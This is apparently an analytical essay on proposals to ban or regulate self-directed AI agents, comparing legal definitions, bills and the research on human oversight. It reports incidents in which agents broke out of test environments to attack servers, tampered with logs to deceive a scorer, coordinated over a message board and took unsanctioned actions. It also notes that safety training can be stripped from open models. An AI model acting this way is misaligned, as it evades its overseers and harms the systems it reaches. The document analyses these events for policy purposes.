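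Some figures from OpenAI support this view. When it put models back into the software and instructions that its coding customers use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the test fell to less than 1% of the original level. In the runs OpenAI checked, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Neither safeguard required a human at every step, so the results suggest that better set-up could prevent a lot of the harm while leaving agents to direct much of their own work. However, the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI was assessing its own products.

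Anthropic concludes that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. They occurred in about one run in 23,500, while the unsanctioned actions AISI counted occurred in about one run in 12. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted a broader range of behaviour. But the gap shows how much the results depend on the test, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often AI agents fail in general.

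The damage was also limited. The agents at OpenAI ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, which is serious for a company but far from catastrophic. In Anthropic's worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

Still, bad set-up doesn't explain all of the misbehavior. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Opus 4.7 kept going after it had good evidence that its target was real. OpenAI found that the experimental model had sometimes earned rewards during training for probing systems outside its task, and that such probing increased as training went on. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

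Blaming the set-up is also a weaker argument against a ban than it seems. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI know more about these agents than almost anyone, and all three misjudged their own test environments. An ordinary business that leaves an agent running overnight will probably make more such mistakes.

But none of these cases isolates the effect of removing the human. A proper experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and access, with an attentive supervisor in half of the runs. The closest evidence is OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. That fits the idea that long unsupervised runs are riskier, but agents that run longer also have more time to come across it.

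The incidents also provide little evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse to get one. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one treated the failure as an overloaded service and waited for it to recover. An agent trying to keep control would probably not have waited, though a more capable model might behave differently. Before AISI's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that two companies' reports did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. That is a fair assessment of the risk of break-ins. The incidents support some steps in the argument about global catastrophe, such as agents' ability to coordinate and their willingness to exceed their instructions, but not its conclusion.

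### How well people check

The proposal assumes that AI is safe when humans verify its work. One reason to doubt this is automation bias, people's tendency to rely on an automatic aid when they should be paying attention themselves. Psychologists have studied it since long before there were AI agents.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked volunteers to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that usually alerted them to problems. When it gave no alert for a problem, they noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for volunteers who had no computer, even though the instruments gave both groups the information they needed.

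Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts, though experience helps. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

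A person can also make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both where people alone outperformed the AI. A human checker may therefore add less accuracy as AI improves, although somebody still has to decide whether accurate work is acceptable.

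These experiments mostly involved single recommendations, and supervising an agent is a different job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have replaced routine approval with more selective supervision. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

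The investigation of the July attack shows how hard this supervision can be. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of agents' work, and most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one record and more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators used AI agents to do most of the reading and had to accept much of what those agents reported.

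The AI analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to discover. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. A third described a plainly deceptive act by one of the attackers without making clear that it was deceptive. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack, so they may have shared the faults they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents lied to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

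The attackers had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with these records, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Their written reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. But people use the same records, so a human who reviews them after such tampering may be relying on a false account.

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that governments have ignored this kind of weakness. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on a person to oversee an algorithm, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required of them. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agency and the seller shift the blame to the person who was supposed to check it.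 Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using the algorithm is appropriate and to give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

Green wrote about systems that help officials decide matters such as bail and benefits, not about agents that write software, but his criticism also applies to the reader's rule. If the law allowed any AI that "humans verify", a company could comply by hiring someone to click "approve" 1,000 times a day. Such a rule would protect people only if it also specified what the checker must know, how much time they must have, and who can halt the work.

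The maintainer who rejected the malicious code met most of these conditions, with one proposed change to judge, knowledge of the project, and the power to say no. OpenAI's on-call staff had to interpret an unfamiliar pattern among an enormous number of agents, and advised letting the run continue. So human verification can be a strong protection when the decision is small and the checker is independent, but adding a person to a process too large to follow may achieve very little.

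### Harm with a person in charge

In one of the *Agents of Chaos* cases, the agent asked for human approval and still did the wrong thing. The approval came from a researcher who did not own the agent and had no right to authorise the action. She told the agent a secret by email, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and described resetting its whole email account as a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and approved it again when the agent asked her to confirm. The agent then disabled its own access to email and reported that it had done the job.

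Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not measure how often failures occur, so their results can't show whether human prompting is more or less dangerous than self-prompting. The results do show that a rule requiring a human in the process needs to specify which human.

The human checking an AI's work may be a criminal, and many criminals will check it carefully because they want it to succeed. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand money for keeping it private. That November, it described an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each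 operation. The people chose the targets and decided whether to go further.

AI can help people do serious harm without being an agent. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. The fraudsters' software had to imitate faces and voices, but it didn't have to choose its own goals.

A ban on self-directed AI would not have covered the Arup fraud. It might have slowed the espionage campaign if it had also forbidden agents to run long sequences of steps on their own. But if the law had required only that a human set the goal and approve the important decisions, the spies would have met that requirement.

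## Where a legal line could be drawn

If requiring a human in charge isn't enough, legislators have to decide what else a law should measure. Researchers and members of Congress have suggested an agent's freedom to run code, how often it consults its user, how far ahead it plans, how long it acts alone, how capable it is, how much computing power its developer used, and whether it builds its own successor. These measures disagree about which systems to prohibit, and four cases help to show how:

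1. A chatbot runs on one of the most capable models. It answers a person's questions and has no tools.
2. A coding agent runs on the same model. A developer gives it a goal in the evening, it takes 400 actions overnight, testing its own work as it goes, and the developer reads the result in the morning before merging it into the company's software.
3. A laboratory's agents choose experiments, run them, and use the results to choose more. Researchers have asked for a better successor to the model the agents run on, and they read a summary once a week.
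4. A theorem prover with 7 billion weights invents mathematical problems and tries to solve them. A formal proof checker marks the proofs, and the prover trains on the results inside a sealed computer.

People who fear losing control of AI have the most reason to worry about the laboratory's agents. The theorem prover sets its own tasks just as freely, but it can affect almost nothing. By their standards, a good law would cover the laboratory's agents but not the other three systems.

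### Freedom to act without the user

Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". An inspector could check much of an agent's compliance by looking at which folders, tools and network connections it can reach. The overnight coding agent writes and runs code constantly, but it would stay legal if the developer confined it to a copy of the company's software.

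Constraints can fail, though. OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work in isolation. A law based on an agent's design would have permitted them until they got out, while a law based on the outcome could punish a developer who had honestly tried to comply. This definition also doesn't take into account what the code is for, so the laboratory's agents could design a dangerous successor without exceeding their permissions.

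In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington look at the user instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after the role left to the user:

- An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and either can take over from the other.
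- A consultant gives advice and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something risky.
- An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but the agent asks for nothing.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A developer can make a highly capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run for a week without asking. They suggest measuring how much help an agent needs by testing it with less and less human involvement until its score falls below a chosen threshold.

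"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes autonomy certificates rather than a ban. An outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given its abilities and the environment it works in. The overnight coding agent might get a certificate for the approver level, because nothing reaches the company's software until a person merges it. The theorem prover runs at the observer level, where people only watch, but an assessor could allow that because its computer is sealed. The same assessor could refuse to let the laboratory's agents run at that level.

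This is the most flexible of the researchers' proposals, and it comes close to addressing who verifies the work. However, it leaves the hard judgement to the certifier. A level also describes the user's role on paper, so an approver who clicks "yes" without reading has the same level as one who reads everything. The scale indicates little about who chose the purpose, since an observer may have written a detailed assignment or a single vague sentence.

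### How far ahead an agent plans

Cohen and his co-authors define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan should best serve its goal over a long time horizon. Governments would decide how long the horizon and how capable the agent must be for the ban to apply.

In reinforcement learning, a developer often sets the horizon with a number called the discount factor, written γ. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t times its full value, so most of the weight falls on rewards in the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10,000 when γ is 0.9999. If the agent takes one step a minute, 100 steps last an hour and 40 minutes, and 10,000 last about a week. A regulator could in principle limit γ or the length of the episodes over which an agent collects reward.

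But such a limit would apply only to how a developer trained the agent. A language model has read many human plans that span years, and it may be able to make and follow a long plan even if its training rewarded only short tasks. The developer of the laboratory's agents might have trained each one on jobs that last a few hours, then let them keep notes and work towards a better successor for months. Whether they count as long-term planning agents depends on whether "designed to" refers to the training or to the whole arrangement.

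Because testing a sufficiently capable agent could itself be dangerous, Cohen and his co-authors want regulators to estimate what resources it takes to build one, such as a large amount of computing power or a powerful existing model. Developers would have to report those resources and accept controls on them. Inspectors could count the resources, but the controls would also reach developers who don't intend to build a long-term planning agent, because developers use the same resources to build chatbots.

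Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research has the same fear but proposes a measure that is easier to observe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues for regulating agents by how extensively they operate autonomously, as shown by their sequences of actions. Osogami thinks limits on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) are a poor fit for agents that gain much of their ability from calculating for longer while they run. He also prefers counting actions to measuring an agent's effects on its surroundings, which an inspector may be unable to observe.

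If the law allowed 50 actions in a row without a human decision, the overnight coding agent, which takes 400, would have to stop and wait for a person seven times during the night. The chatbot would be unaffected. The laboratory's agents would need constant approval, which is what supporters of a limit want. But 1,000 agents that each took 49 actions and passed their notes to the next 1,000 could do a great deal of work without any of them reaching the limit. OpenAI's agents left one another messages in July, so a workable rule would have to count the actions of the group.

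A law that limits how many actions an agent can take would also have to define an action. An agent can send 100 separate commands, or write and run one script that carries out all 100. If the script counts as one action, developers will encourage scripts, which are harder for a person to follow than separate commands. Such a limit also treats 400 attempts at a proof the same as 400 changes to a hospital's records, though the changes could do more harm.

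### Combining autonomy with ability

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, tries to avoid restricting harmless systems by covering only those that have several properties at once. His book-length essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that people should not build AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, at least until they know how to keep it under control. Autonomy means acting without detailed human direction, generality means coping with a wide range of tasks, and intelligence means being good at tasks that require thought.

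This handles three of the cases well. The chatbot has generality and intelligence but little autonomy. The theorem prover needs no supervision and may become very good at mathematics, but it can do nothing else. The laboratory's agents have all three properties. The overnight coding agent is harder to classify, because its model is as general and intelligent as the chatbot's and it works overnight without supervision. Aguirre's scheme can accommodate it because he would regulate in tiers, with heavier duties for AI that is strong in more of the three properties. Developers of AI strong in all three would also face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful.

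"High" has no defined threshold, so two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the coding agent rates as "high". Aguirre also proposes numerical caps on computation. No one could use more than 10^27 operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train a model, or run one at more than 10^20 operations per second, unless governments agreed to raise the limits.

Engineers estimate the operations used in training as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens the model reads. For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so Aguirre's training cap would allow a run about 28 times as large. The theorem prover would have used about 6.3 × 10^23 operations if it had read the same text.

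A running cap of 10^20 operations per second might restrain an enormous system, but it would not stop a laboratory from running thousands of agents on its research. A model with 500 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 10^12 in total, to produce one token. At the cap, it could produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies that each write 100 tokens a second. The group of agents that exchanged messages in July had about 1,200 members.

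### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, ban systems with any of six warning signs, and temporarily pause advanced AI.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines this as AI that either "exceeds" people's cognitive abilities in "most domains" or is capable enough to destroy humanity or take away its power, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

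Sanders and Casar used broader wording three weeks earlier in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September. It covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and AI that somebody could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably match people across a broad range of tasks already. The later change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds", and from "a broad range" to "most", makes it easier to argue that the ban applies only to future systems. Neither document specifies whether "human" means an ordinary person or the best expert in each field, which could shift when the ban takes effect by years.

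Casar describes the target differently in interviews. WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026) quotes him describing superintelligent AI as smarter than humans, "impossible for us to control", and able to defy commands to turn off. Most supporters of a ban worry about control, but the first part of the definition measures only ability. A chatbot that outperformed people in most fields would be illegal even if it only answered questions, while an agent of ordinary ability that set its own tasks all day would not count as superintelligence.

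The second part addresses the danger more directly, but someone would have to establish, before a system tried to disempower humanity, that it could. If Cohen is right about testing, the results would be misleading for the systems where the answer matters most.

An older bill, S. 2938, comes closer to the idea of self-direction. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025 to set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, so it would exclude a chatbot that outperformed humans but could not operate on its own for long periods.

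The temporary pause would apply to AI systems based on how much computing power was used to train them. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

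The threshold of 10^25 operations is a hundredth of Aguirre's cap and a tenth of the 10^26 that S. 2938 uses to define an advanced system. The EU's AI Act also uses 10^25, but models above that figure are presumed to pose systemic risk and face extra duties rather than a halt.

The law could limit the number of operations used to train a model, which is easier to measure than intent and which a company can estimate before training starts. But that number has little to do with whether a model sets its own tasks or checks its own work. A limit would stop work on a new version of a chatbot, while a small model like R-Zero, which sets its own exercises and marks its own answers, would fall far below it.

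A company that broke the prohibitions would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Members have kept calling for action since the November elections. Common Dreams reported that on 22 November Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

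### Whether the bill bans AI already on sale

The six warning signs have caused the most trouble. The bill defines these superintelligence precursor characteristics as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to speed up AI research, to hack into computers, to help significantly in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

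Del Schlangen objected in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November that this clause would outlaw models people already use. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the listed traits, inside or outside a company. The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, the leading companies' current models would therefore be illegal. He adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

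"Greatly accelerate" looks like a firmer basis than "automate", the word Schlangen puts most weight on because people can argue about whether a speed-up is great. A developer's lawyer could say that automating "the process" means doing all of it, and OpenAI's agents still needed help with most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. It would be harder to deny a great acceleration at a company that METR thinks is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A press release also doesn't settle what a statute means, and a judge would start from the text.

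The other traits may be even broader. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request, which could count as a capacity to deceive humans. Because the clause forbids possession, it might also apply to a student who has downloaded an openly available model.

Sanders and Casar had partly answered the objection before Schlangen made it. In the press release, Casar said the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". If he wants to halt what current models can do, pointing out that the bill covers them is not a criticism. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests a company could keep a model after removing them. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped AI would lead to medical breakthroughs.

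This reply works for the hacking and weapons traits. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it is reasonable to restrict it today, whether or not it leads to superintelligence. The reply works less well for AI research, because "instead of humans" describes a much narrower set of systems than "greatly accelerate". The overnight coding agent helps researchers who write training software, so it could greatly accelerate AI research even if a person approved every change. Legislators could fix this by writing Casar's phrase into the bill, but they would then have to define it.

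### Banning self-improvement

Two other proposals focus on recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, announced the Human Control Over AI Act at the end of September. Stan (2026) says in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, as well as models that, without human involvement, change their central goals or the systems for containing them and switching them off. Both bans would end once the government has safeguards in place and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of the most advanced models. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

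The part about objectives and controls is attractive because it describes specific acts. A spreadsheet, chatbot or coding agent doesn't need to rewrite its own shutdown controls, however capable it is. This part also covers one fear about self-prompting, that an agent will replace the purpose it was given. But the agent in Cohen's argument never changes its objective, and an agent that has disabled its shutdown controls may be hard to punish. To prevent that, the agency would have to judge beforehand which models were likely to do it.

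The part about self-improvement needs a definition. On *Meet the Press*, Khanna described self-improving AI as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He said nobody can build it yet and nobody should. Taken literally, however, his description fits the theorem prover, which sets its own exercises and learns from the results, and researchers built systems of that kind in 2025. He presumably means AI that can produce a much more powerful successor without people. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* comes closer to this meaning, describing the target as AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives "without human input".

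Casar also wants a narrower law. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. Reason reports that he later told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it should be a priority for the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The skinny bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, because Schlangen found that the Act uses the term only once and doesn't define it.

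AI companies don't share a definition of self-improvement that a law could adopt. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term whenever AI feeds into the improvement of models, and others only when AI does the job fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the same article that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

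Casar could choose among at least three definitions, and each has a serious drawback:

- The law could cover any use of AI to improve AI. This would be simple to state, but it would prohibit ordinary practice throughout the industry, down to a researcher who asks a chatbot to find a bug.
- It could cover AI that does more than a set share of the research. A limit of 25% would have caught Anthropic's August figure of 26%, and a limit of 30% would not. But that figure is the company's own, and a company facing prosecution would have a strong reason to rate differently.
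- It could cover AI that designs and trains a successor with no human decision. This is close to the explanation of the term in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, which describes models that build better versions of themselves "without human input". This definition would be the easiest to satisfy, since a company could add one meeting at which somebody approves the plan.

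Under the last definition, the laboratory's agents might be legal. Researchers gave them their aim and read a summary every week, and a lawyer would count both as human input. A bill that required a human decision about each large experiment would cover these agents, and would also slow the research. Amodei's waiting period avoids the problem of definition by restricting when a new model may do this work, however many people are involved.

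### Requiring oversight without a ban

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and it makes no level of autonomy illegal in itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, policing, border control and critical infrastructure.

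Article 14 is more specific than most proposals about what an overseer needs. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable that person to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

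Human oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. An organisation that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

One paragraph does require people to verify the result when a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data such as a face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. Of these laws and bills, this requirement comes closest to the reader's idea that humans should verify what AI produces. It is practical because each match is a small question that a person can answer, but nobody could confirm 400 overnight actions or months of experiments in the same way.

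For everything else, Article 14 requires a person to be able to step in but doesn't require them to check each result. An agent in a high-risk use could set its own tasks and judge its own work, as long as a capable overseer could understand and stop it. None of the four cases is a high-risk use as described, but Article 14 would apply to the chatbot if an employer used it to screen job applicants. The Act also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and research on AI before anyone puts it on the market, so this duty probably wouldn't apply to the laboratory's agents.

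The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene only after something has gone wrong. The department could then order a company to slow, restrict or shut down an AI system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the incidents that would allow an order, including an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that caused 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify.

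Judging conduct avoids having to define autonomy in advance, and it would not restrict any of the four systems unless they did something the law prohibited. But the bill covers only technology that cost more than $100 million in computing power, that the company offers to outside users, and that brings in at least $500 million a year. Most of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face were copies of an experimental model. The bill might not have applied to them unless regulators treated an unreleased model as part of a product already on sale.

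### The four cases compared

The table assumes that the first three systems run on a model that was trained with between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and does not yet outperform people in most fields. "Caught" means the rule would prohibit or halt the system. For proposals that don't specify a number, the table uses the examples above (a certificate that allows nothing beyond the approver level, and a limit of 50 actions).

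| Proposed line | Chatbot | Overnight coding agent | Laboratory's agents | Theorem prover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running code beyond set limits (Mitchell and colleagues) | Not caught | Not caught while the limits hold | Not caught while the limits hold | Not caught |
| Autonomy certificate (Feng and colleagues) | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught, unless the assessor allows for the sealed computer |
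| Capable long-term planning agent (Cohen and co-authors) | Not caught | Probably not caught | Depends on what "designed to" covers | Not caught |
| Long runs of autonomous actions (Osogami) | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Caught, if a proof attempt is an action |
| High autonomy, generality and intelligence (Aguirre) | Not caught | Borderline | Caught | Not caught |
| Superintelligence definition (Sanders and Casar) | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not caught |
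| Precursor traits (Sanders and Casar) | Probably caught | Caught | Caught | Possibly caught, for modifying its own functions |
| Pause at 10^25 operations (Sanders and Casar) | New versions halted | New versions halted | Work on the successor halted | Not caught |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Not caught | Not caught | Caught, if weekly summaries are not human input | Caught only on a literal reading |
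| "Skinny bill" (Casar) | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Probably caught | Depends on the definition |
| Article 14 (EU) | No ban | No ban | No ban, probably exempt | No ban |

The legal lines that reliably cover the laboratory's agents tend to cover other AI systems too. A limit on actions stops the coding agent, although a person set its goal and will read its work. The precursor clause also covers the coding agent, and probably a chatbot that acts only when somebody types a question. A computing-power threshold applies equally to all three systems because they share a model, even though people supervise them very differently.

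The narrower definitions tend to miss the laboratory's agents or leave it unclear whether they are covered. Mitchell and colleagues' definition depends on agents crossing a boundary that the laboratory's agents may never need to cross. The superintelligence definition would apply only once the agents' work had succeeded, and by then they could have finished the system the law was meant to prevent.

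Aguirre's combination sorts the cases best, with only the coding agent in doubt, because its wording leaves a lot to the inspector's judgement. The certificates do nearly as well for the same reason. A criminal law with a 20-year sentence needs to be more precise than a licensing scheme, because people have to know in advance whether they would be breaking it. That favours using the vaguer tests to decide who needs a licence and keeping prison for specific acts, such as disabling a safeguard or running a system without approval. Khanna's proposal comes closest to this arrangement.

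### Writing a rule about prompting and verifying

None of these proposals measures whether AI prompts and verifies itself. A more direct rule might prohibit anyone from running an AI system that starts tasks no person chose and acts on results no person accepted. The chatbot and the coding agent would be legal under this rule. Whether the other two cases would be legal depends heavily on how the rule defines "task", "accept" and "act".

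Whether the laboratory's agents are legal depends on what counts as a task. The researchers chose the overall task, "build a better successor", which would make the agents legal, but the agents chose nearly all of the individual experiments. A legislator could settle this by requiring a person to choose any experiment that used more than, say, 10^21 operations, a ten-thousandth of the pause threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Companies use a similar rule when they let employees spend small sums without permission. The law would need to add up the operations used in related experiments, or a laboratory could avoid the limit by splitting a large experiment into a hundred small ones.

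The law would have to define "accept" as more than a click. Article 14 is a starting point, since it requires an overseer who understands the system and can override it. The law might also have to limit how much work one person may accept in a day.

The word "act" could cover a theorem prover that uses its own results to choose its next exercises, which nobody needs to forbid. The rule could be limited to results that have an effect outside a sealed computer or go into a model other people will use. It would then not apply to the prover as long as its owner kept it on a sealed computer. A company that wanted to sell the improved prover would need somebody to accept it first.

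Even with these definitions, the rule would prohibit the hourly routine that finds bug reports and fixes the bugs, if the fixes went live without anyone reading them. That might be sensible for a hospital's software, but it would be excessive for a small shop's website, whose owner could already be liable for the damage. To exempt the shop, legislators would need a further test of how capable the system is or how much harm it could do, and the rule would begin to resemble Aguirre's. It would then mainly affect AI research at a few large companies, the same activity that Khanna and Casar want to restrict.

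## Whether a ban would hold and what it would cost

Even a rule written for a few large companies has to account for everyone who can use their models, because anyone with access to a capable model can build an agent that prompts itself with very little work. Legislators who want to prevent this may have to restrict the models themselves, which would also affect people who only want a better chatbot.

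### A loop around a finished model

On 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a game developer called Toran Bruce Richards published a free program named AutoGPT. GPT-4 took in text and replied to it, and AutoGPT turned it into an agent without changing the model.

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program added a list of commands, such as searching the web or writing a file, and asked GPT-4 for a plan, a criticism of that plan and the next command. It carried out the command, added the result to the prompt and asked again. By default, it waited for the user to approve each command, but the user could turn off this step by typing one extra word to start the program in continuous mode.

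Within days of Auto-GPT's release, somebody had set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter. Nothing came of this, partly because agents built this way worked badly. They repeated steps, lost track of their goals and ran up bills. The code that ran GPT-4 in a loop was easy to write, but the model wasn't good enough to make much use of it. Companies later built more reliable agents largely by training models on long tasks with tools.

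A government can't realistically stop people from writing the loop that runs these agents, because it is short, they can write it in private, and ordinary coding agents use the same design. It has a better chance of stopping companies from training models that work well in such a loop. But training a model to reason and program better for other purposes will probably also make it work better in a loop, so a ban on training "agents" might not be enough.

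### Where an inspector could look

If a regulator cannot directly control whether agents set their own tasks and check their own work, it could look instead at how people use models, how companies train them, or who owns the chips.

When customers use a model on a company's servers, the company receives every request. An agent's requests are recognisable because the same text comes back every few seconds with the result of the last command added to the end. The law could require the company to cut off an agent after, say, 50 of these requests unless a person replied. But the company can't easily tell a person who types "continue" from a script that does, and it can't see whether anybody reads the finished work.

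A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it is hard to hide. Inspectors could also read the training code and see whether the company was rewarding the model for long unsupervised tasks. But they could not reliably predict what the finished model could do, and they might miss later, much smaller training runs, which can add skills to an existing model.

Chips are the easiest of the three to count, and a government can count them before any training begins. But knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is used for, because a hospital's image-reading software may run on the same hardware as a dangerous agent. So rules about chips and training are easier to enforce than a rule about loops, but they restrict far more work that is harmless.

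### Models that nobody can recall

A company can watch how customers use a model only while the model stays on its servers. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads these open-weight models can run them privately, put them in a loop and train them further. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a Llama model with 70 billion weights, using one graphics processor and less than $200.

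Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it put the average lag at about three months. That year it also found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card caught up with the frontier within about a year. These figures are rough guides, because the lag changes with each major release and a model that scores well on tests may still be a poor agent.

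The lag between closed and open models matters for the timing of a ban. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first one capable of running a dangerous agent. If open models are three months behind, anyone can download an equivalent in April. A government that waited for proof of danger would have those three months to pass a law and stop the open release. If the open model's developer were abroad, the government would also need another government's help.

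### A treaty that starts with the chips

The most detailed plan for such cooperation is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main rules are:

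- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
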